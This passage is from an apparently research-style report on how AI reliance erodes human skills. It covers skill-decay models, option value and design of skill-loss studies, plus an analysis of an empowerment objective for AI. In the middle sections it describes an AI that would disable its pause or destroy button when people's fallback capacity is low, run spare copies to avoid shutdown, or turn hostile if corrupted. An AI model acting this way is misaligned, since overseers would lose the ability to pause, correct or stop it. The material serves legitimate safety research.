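- **Unassisted practice.** If people must do 20% of tasks without AI, average skill settles at 0.31 instead of 0.16. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct, but people still lose more than two thirds of full skill. It takes 40% practice to keep average skill above half.
- **Periodic AI failures.** If the AI never fails, skill settles at 0.13. If it is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settles at 0.35, because every outage forces people to practise. The simulation counts that practice but not the work that goes wrong during the outage.

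### How well the model holds up

Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from their equations, and that current evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the tipping behaviour. Even the evidence for the rates is weak, since each rate comes from a single measured decline.

The estimated rates of decline are questionable. The endoscopy rate relies on the colonoscopy study whose results Margondai and colleagues call contested. The navigation rate starts from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory loss, which doesn't by itself give the size of the loss. For pilots, Park and colleagues read a 38% failure rate on some simulator tasks as a 38% loss of capability. But if every pilot slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, all of them would fail after only a small loss. The often-quoted 25-fold spread in the rates compares a rate per session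 with a rate per month. In the same units, the endoscopists' rate is about 43 times the pilots'.

The broadest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international comparison of school pupils, in 15 countries. The model fits 102 scores with three parameters and does better than the alternatives on a standard criterion that rewards simplicity. However, the fit uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and people with internet access don't necessarily delegate their mathematics. PISA also tests a new group of fifteen-year-olds each time, so lower scores would mean that pupils had learned less, not that anyone had forgotten. The average fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

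The claim that matters most here is that recovery is very slow. With the AI off, $D=0$ and the equation can be solved by hand. Starting from no skill, the time to reach skill $H$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{H+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-H)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, getting halfway takes about $4.6/\alpha$. This time depends almost entirely on which of Park and colleagues' three values of $\alpha$ applies.

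| Where the learning rate comes from | $\alpha$ | Time from no skill to half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when fitting the four forgetting rates | 1 | About 5 sessions, weeks or months |
| Assumed in the simulations | 0.05 | About 92 steps |
| Fitted to school scores | 0.013 | About 350 years |

Park and colleagues say in their supplement that the second case takes about 2,000 steps. That number is $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, the time full recovery would take if people kept learning at their slow initial rate, but in the model people learn faster as they improve. In the main text, Park and colleagues report recovery in 78 steps with the same $\varepsilon$.

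They also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own school-score rates imply a much shorter recovery. Assuming those rates are per year, total delegation for a decade would lower the average pupil's skill from 0.64 to about 0.61, and pupils would regain the difference in about eight years. Recovery would take centuries only if the slow learning rate from the school scores were combined with a much faster forgetting rate from another source.

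Learning doesn't always require existing skill. Every payroll clerk began with no knowledge of payroll and learned it from someone. Park and colleagues reply in effect that one can't learn calculus without algebra, but a clerk who has forgotten payroll can still read and add. In their own calculations, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery from 78 steps to 28, and they conclude that policy should protect training programmes and documentation.

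The equation makes more sense if $H$ is the skill of a whole profession. When fewer people can do the job, fewer can teach it, so learning would slow down as skill disappeared. Under this interpretation, the nearly absorbing state is a profession with no teachers left.

### Keeping a skill when nobody knows if it will be needed

So far the penalty has depended on how hard a skill is to recover. Economists have a separate reason for caution about irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry in the same year, pointed out that a decision-maker who can wait and learn should require a stronger case before destroying something for good. The value of the information gained by waiting is called quasi-option value. In the standard example, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through, a government can turn a forest into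 farmland now or wait to find out how valuable the forest is. If it clears the forest now, it can't use that information to decide whether to keep the forest.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that could let its payroll skills lapse. Suppose that keeping the clerks in practice costs $10,000 a year. The firm has a 25% chance of needing their skills next year, in which case having them is worth $60,000. It will know by the end of this year whether it will need them.

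| Choice | This year | Next year, if needed | Next year, if not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the skill go now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep it for both years | 0 | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Keep it this year, then decide | 0 | 60 | 10 | 22.5 |

A firm that compares only the first two rows gives up the skill, while one that also considers the third keeps it for a year. The quasi-option value is 2.5, the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better of the other two choices.

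If a side-effect penalty prices the lost skill at its expected use, 15, an AI that can save the firm 20 by giving up the skill will do so. If the price is 22.5, which includes the value of being free to give the skill up later, the AI will keep it for now. The OECD chapter stresses that quasi-option value is a reminder to compare all the choices, not an extra benefit to add to the others. If an AI already plans for what the firm might learn next year, adding quasi-option value to the penalty would count the same thing twice.

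The argument depends on the cost of relearning. Suppose the firm could let the skill go and later pay a fee to restore it in time. It should let the skill go if the fee is below 40 and wait if the fee is above 40. At 50 or more it would never pay the fee, so for this decision the loss is effectively permanent.

If the firm waits, it never gets back the 10 it would have saved this year, and if it would learn nothing by waiting, it has no reason to wait. Quasi-option value may also be small. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For payroll, a roughly correct estimate of the chance of needing the clerks would probably matter more too.

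### Which losses are irreversible

Skill loss should not be called irreversible when the people who have forgotten the skill are still available and willing to practise. The evidence on relearning is thin, but it suggests that people learn faster the second time, and the case for near-permanent dependence depends on a learning rate that nobody has measured. For these losses, it is more useful to state the time and cost of relearning.

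A loss is irreversible in the strict sense when nobody remains who could do the work or teach it, and people couldn't relearn it from the records with the AI off. Even then, trying to relearn it usually has some chance of success, which the undiscounted penalty can reflect. Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on whose loss it is. A doctor who spent their training years watching software read scans may never become as good as they would have been, while the profession recovers within a few years by training others properly.

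Other skills fall between these cases. People could recover them, but too late. It is better to call these skills unavailable by a given date, because the remedy is different. A firm can keep a few clerks in practice, or arrange for the work to wait. Harm done in the meantime can still be permanent, as it is for patients whose adenomas the endoscopists miss while relearning.

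## Building a chance of AI failure into the AI's objective

A fallback penalty corrects a reward for some other task. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead drop the task reward and make people's power the AI's whole objective. They revised the theory in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI acts to keep a wide range of goals within people's reach, without trying to work out what anyone actually wants. An optional addition would protect fallback capacity by making the AI plan as though it could stop working at any time.

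### From one goal to everyone's power

A goal $g$ is a set of states that a person $h$ might want, such as all the states in which the staff have their wages. The person's capability to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average is over the possible next states $s'$ if the person pursues $g$, other people behave as the AI's model predicts, and the AI follows its own policy. The discount $\gamma_h$ is below 1, so a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps scores $\gamma_h^3$.

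This measure combines the two published deviation measures. Like reachability, it is a discounted chance of reaching a target, but the target can be a set of states. It is also an attainable utility for a reward function that gives 1 when the person first reaches the set. Unlike the originals, it measures what people can attain, using a model of how fallible people behave.

One person's power, in bits, is

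$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. The exponent $\zeta$ represents the preference for reliable options described earlier. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for symmetry: if pure chance picks one of $k$ outcomes and the person has no influence, power is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of its value under full control.

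The next step adds up people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

This gives the least powerful people the most influence on the total. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P = 1$, while one person with 4 bits and another with 1 give only 0.83, although they have more bits between them. No gain to another person who also had 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last binary choice (from 1 bit to 0). An AI that served only its own user, like the assistants Yang and colleagues studied, would have no such restraint on reducing other people's choices.

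Finally, the AI looks ahead. In the version that is easiest to compute, long-term power is

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\right]$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor and $\eta$ sets how strongly it avoids periods of low power. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits beat one step at 1 bit followed by one at 3. The AI then favours actions that lead to higher $L$, but with some randomness, because pushing an imperfect measure to its maximum could do harm that the measure misses.

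### How dependence can look like power

The weak point for fallback capacity is in the first formula, where the AI follows its own policy. Whatever the AI would do for people counts as something people can attain. Take an office manager with eight possible goals, such as getting wages out and closing the books. Ignoring delays, invented figures for two ways of working might look like this:

| | Power while the AI works | Power after it stops |
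|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything and the staff forget how | 3.0 bits (all eight goals certain) | 0.7 bits (two goals at 90%) |
| The staff do part of the work and stay in practice | 2.85 bits (all eight at 95%) | 2.7 bits (all eight at 90%) |

The basic measure uses only the middle column, because in the AI's model of the future, the AI never stops. The AI therefore takes over all the work, and the measure counts this as a 0.15-bit gain in human power.

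### The defunct rate

Their remedy is to wrap the AI's world model in a second model with one extra transition. At each step there is a chance, here called $\phi$, that the AI becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently, and from then on "passes", which is the same as the no-op. The AI then takes the right-hand column of the table into account when it plans. The chance of failure also makes long projects that only the AI can finish less valuable. At 2% a month, the AI has only a 78% chance of completing a twelve-month project.

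Heitzig and Potham propose this in a few lines of an appendix. In 2025 they wrote that it will prevent policies that make people depend too much on the AI, and in 2026 they wrote that it should. They have not tested it. Their 2025 experiment put a simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid, and in all five runs the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment had no defunct rate, and the person needed no more help once the door was open, so dependence could not appear.

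They do specify that $\phi$ should exceed $1-\gamma_r$, without giving a reason. One reading is that this makes the AI care about the future without it roughly as much as the future with it. If failure is permanent, the share of the AI's discounted future that falls after the failure is

$$\frac{\gamma_r\,\phi}{1-\gamma_r+\gamma_r\,\phi}$$

At $\phi = 1-\gamma_r$ this is almost exactly half.

Whether the suggested minimum failure rate of 1 in 100 is enough depends on how long each failure lasts. For the office manager, with $\xi = \eta = 1$ and nobody relearning anything, keeping the staff in practice gives higher long-term power once the AI is off for about 2.8% of its discounted future. With a monthly discount of 0.99, that requires a failure rate of about 1 in 3,400 per month if failures are permanent, and about 1 in 35 if each lasts a month. The suggested minimum is far more than enough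 in the first case and too low in the second. A designer therefore has to choose the length of failures as well as their rate, and the length may matter more.

It also matters that $\phi$ is fixed. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever the agent does, as it is with a constant defunct rate. If the AI instead estimated its own failure rate from the world, it could raise $L$ by making itself harder to switch off, for instance by running spare copies, while the staff went on forgetting how to do the work.

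The appendix has a harsher variant in which the AI may become corrupt. Once it does, the model reverses the sign on human power, as if the AI were working to minimise it. People would then need a fallback that works against a hostile system, which is a much higher standard than managing without a helpful one. Keeping the staff practised wouldn't be enough if the corrupt AI still controlled the bank account.

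### When the AI keeps its pause button working

The same objective determines what the AI does about its own off switches. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham model an AI that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A person can attain $y$ goals while the AI is working and only $x$ while it is paused or destroyed. The 2025 version makes clear that these are effective numbers of goals, not bits. A working pause button adds one more goal, because the person can also choose whether the AI runs.

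Suppose the person pauses the AI with probability $p$ at each step. The button is worth one extra goal at every step but costs $y-x$ goals during each pause. When $x$ and $y$ are large and fairly close, the AI therefore leaves it enabled only if

$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y-x) < 1$$

In a simulation with $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the AI disabled the button once the pause probability exceeded about 1/11.

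Here $x$ is fallback capacity. The table keeps everything else the same and lowers $x$, using their exact formulas with $\xi\eta = 1$.

| Goals people can attain while the AI is paused | Highest pause probability at which the button keeps working |
|---|---|
| 98 | 1 in 2 |
| 90 | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 1 in 97 |
| 20 | 1 in 377 |

If someone pauses the AI one step in twenty, the AI leaves the pause button working at $x = 90$ but disables it at $x = 50$. Its objective and the person's habits haven't changed, but the staff have forgotten some of their skills. An AI can therefore become more likely to resist being paused simply because it has been helpful for a long time.

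The formulas treat each step separately, so a pause lasts one step unless the person chooses it again. Longer pauses would lower the limit. If pauses lasted ten steps on average, the limit at $x = 90$ would fall from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 90.

The destroy button is harder to protect because the loss is permanent. For most settings, the AI disables it. In an example in the 2025 paper, $y$ is 100 and the person pauses the AI with probability 1 in 100. If the chance that they destroy it is 1 in 1,000 per step, the AI leaves both buttons enabled only when $x$ is at least about 92, so people would have to keep nearly all their capacity. If that chance is 1 in 100, the AI never leaves both enabled.

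People are also reluctant to stop an AI they can't do without. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions would reduce what people lose by stopping it. In the button model these would raise $x$, which would make people more willing to press the button and the AI more willing to leave it working.

The defunct rate should help too, since it gives the AI a reason to keep $x$ high. But the button model doesn't include a defunct rate, so nobody has worked out how the rate and the button interact. When $x$ is low, the AI can either rebuild people's skills or disable the button, and disabling the button is much quicker.

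A designer could try to solve the button problem by making the AI ignore the possibility of shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that if an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever some unriggable event happens, nothing it does can affect that reward, so it plans as though the event were impossible. They call this effective disbelief. An AI that plans as though it will never be powered off has no reason to prevent it, but it also has no reason to leave people able to cope if it happens. Carey and Everitt find a related problem in an early method for making an AI indifferent to whether people tell it to shut down, because the AI need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown. They prefer a later version, causal indifference, in which the AI prepares for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes.

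### What a designer has to supply

The designer no longer has to estimate a baseline of what people could do if the AI had never acted, which is the biggest simplification compared with a fallback penalty. An AI that expects it might fail is scored on the capacity it would leave behind, whatever the cause of any shortfall, so a supplier can't excuse one by arguing that the staff would have forgotten anyway. But the AI also has a reason to build up skills people never had and may not want.

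The scaling factor $\beta$ also disappears. It doesn't correspond to anything in the world, while a failure rate can at least be compared with a record of outages.

The disadvantage of the power objective is that the designer has to model much more. The penalty requires predicting how people would manage particular tasks without the AI. The power objective also requires predicting how they would pursue every possible goal with it, including what they expect of one another. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" if training produces a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of human behaviour. For fallback capacity, the dangerous error would be to overestimate how quickly people can resume a task, for example by predicting that clerks could take payroll back within a week.

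The list of goals is also a problem. All goals count equally, so a goal that the designer happens to divide into ten variants counts about ten times. One suggestion is to make every possible state a goal, which removes that choice, but the weights then depend on how the model describes the world. Another is to weight goals by how likely people are to have them. Neither approach gives extra weight to rare emergencies.

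Some designers won't want to give up the task reward. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could assist its user as usual, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power. If the calculation of expected power included a defunct rate, this constraint would be close to a fallback penalty with an infinitely large $\beta$. Heitzig and Potham note that such a constraint may leave the AI with no permissible action.

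### Warning time and a wrong failure rate

In the basic version, failure comes without warning, so the AI has to keep people ready all the time. A designer can add warning by putting a countdown into the world model. If staff can relearn everything in three months and the AI always gets three months' warning, its best plan is to let them forget and teach them during the countdown. The fallback penalty has the same weakness if its counterfactual includes a warning period. The failure model makes it easy to mix the two cases, for example by giving warning in nine failures out of ten, and even a small share of failures without warning can justify regular practice.

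Using a constant rate also assumes that failure is as likely after ten years as on the first day. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses a proposal for an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work as long as it can't reach its off switch. People might come to depend on it completely before it finds a way to the switch. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never, which would move the failures to the period before anyone depends on it. Going back to a slightly weaker model might also work, provided the damage isn't too immediate. But if the AI reached the switch because of a widely publicised discovery, older models may be able to use that discovery too. Setting a failure rate separately for each AI would not account for this.

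If the assumed failure rate is too low, the AI behaves as if it could never fail. In the office example with month-long outages, any rate below about 1 in 35 leads it to take over everything. When it then fails, the manager has 0.7 bits of power instead of a possible 2.7. If the rate is too high, the manager loses only 0.15 bits while the AI is working, which is a reason to err on the high side, up to a point. An AI that assumed a 5% monthly chance of permanent failure would expect only a 54% chance of lasting a year. It would then turn down year-long projects that only it could finish, such as moving the firm's records to a new system, even if it was in fact very reliable.

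## Measuring lost skill in individual people

Calculating either a fallback penalty or a failure rate requires an estimate of how well people would do without the AI. The most direct way to get one is a withdrawal test, which means taking the AI away and measuring what people can do. The results are easy to misread, because people can score badly without an AI for many reasons besides lost skill.

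### How to design a withdrawal test

Suppose a firm's clerks have used an AI for payroll for two years. The firm switches it off for a day, gives the clerks a set of test payslips, and finds that they get 60% right. They may never have done better than that, so to measure lost skill the firm also needs a score from before they started using the AI.

The earlier test has to be hard enough to separate strong people from weak ones. In their larger fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues first gave everyone three easy problems, and people who went on to use the chatbot in different ways did about equally well on them. Yet participants who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the control group, which had no chatbot. Leaving the chatbot unused is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably stronger or keener from the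 start, and three easy problems were too few to reveal it.

Researchers have to decide at random who gets the AI, because people who choose to use it may differ in skill from those who don't. In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 participants arranged six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which some of them could get help, then worked alone again. A simulated AI revealed the correct place of one object per request and deducted points each time. In the final solo phase, people who had asked for help correctly placed 3.42 objects a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But those with access chose whether to ask, and people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more.

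The fair comparison is between the three randomly assigned groups. From the first phase to the last, the group without help improved by 1.95 objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. That order fits the idea that help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak, since chance alone would put the cheap-help group that far behind about one time in ten. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, and the cheap-help group was slower. About 40% of the people who could get help never asked for any, which would dilute a real effect.

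A control group has to keep doing the work without the AI for as long as the other group works with it. In the puzzle study, people who never used help nearly doubled their rate, from 2.03 to 3.86. Someone whose rate stayed at 2.03 would seem unharmed in a before-and-after comparison, even though they had fallen far behind. The control group serves as the inaction baseline in the penalty. It also accounts for other changes during that time, such as fatigue or a new tax rule that makes payslips harder for everyone.

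A test given right after the AI is removed measures what would happen on the first day of an outage. It also picks up annoyance and surprise, so Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar too and removed it at the same moment. Pay also matters. Their participants earned the same whatever they answered and could skip any problem, which is a good way to measure willingness to try but makes skill harder to measure. The puzzle study paid for each correct answer, which is closer to a real outage, when people have a reason to make an effort.

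A delayed test, given days or weeks later, distinguishes a temporary drop in skill from a lasting one. But the immediate test is itself practice and can restore some of the lost skill before the delayed test. One remedy is to give the immediate test to a random half of each group and test the other half only later. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. They cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework.

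The last element is a relearning phase. Everyone goes on working without the AI, and the researchers test them at intervals until the AI group catches up with the control group or stops improving. This is the part that a fallback penalty needs most. Let $Y^C_k$ and $Y^A_k$ be the average scores, from 0 to 1, of the control group and the AI group $k$ months after removal. Then

$$\hat{d}_g = \max\Big(0,\; (1-\gamma_h)\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_h^{\,k}\,\big(Y^C_k - Y^A_k\big)\Big)$$

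estimates the contribution of task $g$ to the penalty $d_W$, before weighting, provided the gap has closed by month $K$. Suppose the AI group starts 30 points behind and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9. If the gap shrinks to 15 points after one month, 6 after two and nothing after three, the estimate is 0.05. If it closes evenly over ten months, the estimate is 0.12. A single test on the first day would give the same 30 points in both cases.

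Finally, the groups have to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For the effect in Liu and colleagues' larger experiment, $d = 0.2$, that means about 390. They had about 290, so an exact repeat would miss the effect about a third of the time. A firm with twenty clerks, ten in each group, could reliably detect only a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, which is enormous. A good pretest helps, since it cuts the required number by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. Even with $\rho = 0.7$, the firm could detect only about 0.9. Most firms would have to test each clerk many times, pool results with other firms, or borrow estimates from published studies.

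### Skill that people never gained

Most of the published experiments tested people who were still learning the task. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the school mathematics experiment mentioned earlier. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. They practised with an unrestricted chatbot, a guided tutor or no AI, and then all sat an exam without AI.

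Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them did a short warm-up task beforehand and a 14-question quiz afterward, both without AI.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports a trial in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science tasks outside their usual work. One group had GPT-4 and about 20 minutes of training in using it, and the control group had similar training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant attempted two 90-minute tasks and then answered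 technical questions without ChatGPT.

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese school students over 30 months as they started using AI at different times. It compared the change in each adopter's results with the change among students who had not adopted AI, and did not use random assignment.

The table gives each result relative to people without AI.

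| Who | While using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students with an unrestricted chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Turkish students with a guided tutor | Practice scores 127% higher | No significant difference |
| Programmers learning Trio | About two minutes faster, not significant | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
| Consultants doing data science | 49, 20 and 17 points higher on three tasks | No better on technical questions |
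| Chinese students using AI for homework | Homework scores 18% higher, in 30% less time | Monthly exam scores 20% lower within six months |

In every row, people's results with the AI are a bad guide to their results without it, but none of these results show that people forgot something they once knew. The Turkish students were learning new material and the programmers were using a library that was new to them, so their lower scores mean that they learned less than the control groups. This counts as a loss of fallback capacity under the inaction baseline, but not under the starting-state baseline.

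The programmers' result may be overstated, because small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. With 26 people in each group, Shen and Tamkin had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and they found one of 0.74. They left code-writing questions out of the quiz to reduce the effect of syntax errors on the scores, so the quiz didn't test whether the AI group had learned less about writing code with Trio. According to Anthropic, the gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin also sorted people into six patterns of AI use. Average scores ranged from 24% for people who kept asking the AI to fix their code to 86% for people who had it write the code and then made sure they understood it. These averages are only suggestive, because each pattern had a handful of people, who chose for themselves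 how to use the assistant.

The consultants lost no skill relative to the control group, so this evidence suggests their loss of fallback capacity is zero, even though their output would fall to its former level without ChatGPT. A manager who judged them by their assisted work would think the firm had gained several hundred people who could do data science. The test of what they knew was crude, though. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, lists just five questions, one of which asks for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Nobody answered comparable questions beforehand, so we can't tell from the trial whether either group learned anything. Only about half of the consultants assigned to a group finished, but the dropout rates in the two groups were similar enough that this probably didn't distort the result.

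One finding from the experiment does point to harm. Afterward, the ChatGPT group rated the model's chance of solving problems it can't solve 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. People who overrate an AI are less likely to notice that they need their own skills.

The Chinese data are useful because they cover a long period. Scores on entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop emerged only after about two years, which suggests that experiments lasting an hour could miss most of the loss. But families decided when to adopt AI, so if students tend to turn to it when they start to struggle, some of the decline would have happened anyway. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, cautions against applying the 17% figure from Turkey to education in general, because it comes from particular mathematics problems and one generation of AI.

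### Effort that people withdrew

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in all, the third on reading comprehension. They recorded skipped problems separately, which lets us work out how much of the gap came from giving up. The table shows results for the final three problems, which everyone faced without AI. The last column covers problems that were neither solved nor skipped.

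| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Tried and got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first run | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second run | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved. This is only a rough way to separate lost effort from lost skill, because some people skip problems they can't do, and others submit careless answers because they have stopped trying. The difference in skipping in the second run was also small enough that it could be due to chance. But people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot, so a drop in effort is a natural explanation for much of the result.

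Liu and colleagues suggest that watching an AI finish a task in seconds changes people's idea of how long the task should take, so working alone feels harder than it did before. In their account, this makes people more likely to use the AI again and gives them fewer chances to find out what they can do unaided.

Participants' own reports from a larger set of experiments fit this. Huxiu's *与ChatGPT合作更高效，但为何也可能让人更没动力？* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes four online experiments with 3,562 people, which Wu and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in 2025. Participants wrote texts such as promotional posts and performance reviews. Some did one task with ChatGPT and the next alone, and others did both alone. ChatGPT improved the work, but people who then switched to working alone reported less interest and more boredom than before. They also felt more in control. These reports describe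 feelings and do not measure effort. Shen and Tamkin, who cite the same experiments, say only that the improvement did not carry over to the solo task.

The reason people do badly affects how long the penalty lasts. Wages go unpaid whether the clerks have forgotten how to do payroll or can't face doing it, but effort may come back within the hour once something is at stake, while a forgotten procedure takes longer to recover. A test that pays for correct answers and continues for several weeks could distinguish the two causes.

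### Skill that professionals lost

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to study people who had it. The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known attempt with AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the doctors, all in Poland, had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They started using an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the live video. It was available on some days and not on others, which created a withdrawal test of sorts. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

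That is a fall of about a fifth among very experienced doctors doing their normal work, a much more realistic setting than any of the experiments above. But the study lacks most of the elements of a skill test described earlier. It didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and it had no control group of similar doctors who carried on without it. The doctors were also still using the AI on other days, so the figures don't show what would have happened after a few weeks without it.

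The missing control group matters because the patients changed too. Margondai and colleagues report that the groups before and after differed in characteristics that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find adenomas in 50% of higher-risk patients and 10% of lower-risk ones. If the share of higher-risk patients fell from 46% to 31%, the overall detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill. That is a large shift over a few months, but it could happen if, for instance, staff booked more of the higher-risk patients for days when the AI was available.

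Critics also point out that only nineteen doctors took part. In a group that small, a bad quarter for a few doctors could move the average, however many patients they examined, so the result may not show whether doctors in general lose skill.

Two other measures, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions, did not fall significantly. The result for advanced lesions is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because they are less common and a real decline would be hard to see without many more patients. The result for adenomas per colonoscopy is stronger evidence. If the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients but about as many in total, they must have found more, on average, in the patients where they still found any, which would be odd if they had lost skill. Still, the study may have been too small to confirm a real fall.

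The study also doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope, which is when they mainly look for adenomas. The detection rate alone therefore can't distinguish doctors who had become worse at recognising adenomas from doctors who had started to hurry. In Lenharo's account, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians who use such tools constantly may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them. That explanation is partly about effort, which the word "deskilling" doesn't describe well.

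The least damaging objection seems to be that a randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI. The pooled data Appiah cites show a substantial benefit, and doctors could come to rely on a tool even if it doesn't help them.

Yuichi Mori, one of the study's co-authors, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. There doesn't seem to be a replication yet. A better study would introduce the AI to hospitals in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a control group, and would record inspection times. The drop of six percentage points is a reason to take skill loss among professionals seriously, but it is still too uncertain to use in a penalty without also trying a value of zero.

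Lenharo also describes an older case that is closer to that of the payroll clerks. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, with no AI in it, for more than a decade. When the system went away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This study had no control group either, and people forget things over ten years for many reasons. But the accountants had handed over the work for much longer than anyone in the AI experiments, and they had forgotten specific procedures, for which effort is a less likely explanation.

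The longest record of how automation affects skill comes from pilots, who have worked with it for decades. Margondai and colleagues regard aviation as the best-established template for these effects. They rely on the 2014 study by Casner and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which pilots kept their manual skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

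The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did worst at debugging, which is the same kind of skill as diagnosing a failure in a cockpit. Programmers and pilots are very different groups, so this may be coincidence. If it isn't, a test that only asks payroll clerks to fill in ordinary payslips could miss the most important loss of skill. The test should also include an unannounced fault, such as a tax table from the wrong year, and a payment file that the bank has partly rejected, so that the clerks must decide whom to pay first.

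Evidence from aviation is a limited guide to skill loss from AI. Pilots learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, and they still take simulator tests. A clerk who joins a firm after AI has taken over payroll has neither advantage.

### Studies that found no loss, or gains that lasted

Many experiments have found that people do as well or better after using AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials that later tested students without AI, with mixed results. In a trial by Franco and colleagues, students with unrestricted or guided access attempted fewer practice questions than students without access, but scored about the same on an unassisted exam. In another trial, medical learners who had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a 214-question orthopaedics exam. In a third, 95 undergraduates with no background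 in construction studied engineering material. Those who prompted the AI in a structured way scored 0.86 standard deviations above those who had only lecture slides, while unguided use made almost no difference.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran a randomised experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with payments for good results. Access to an AI tutor improved their learning and did not lead them to read less. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, mathematics scores rose by 17% for those who received hints from ChatGPT and by 1.85% for those who received no help.

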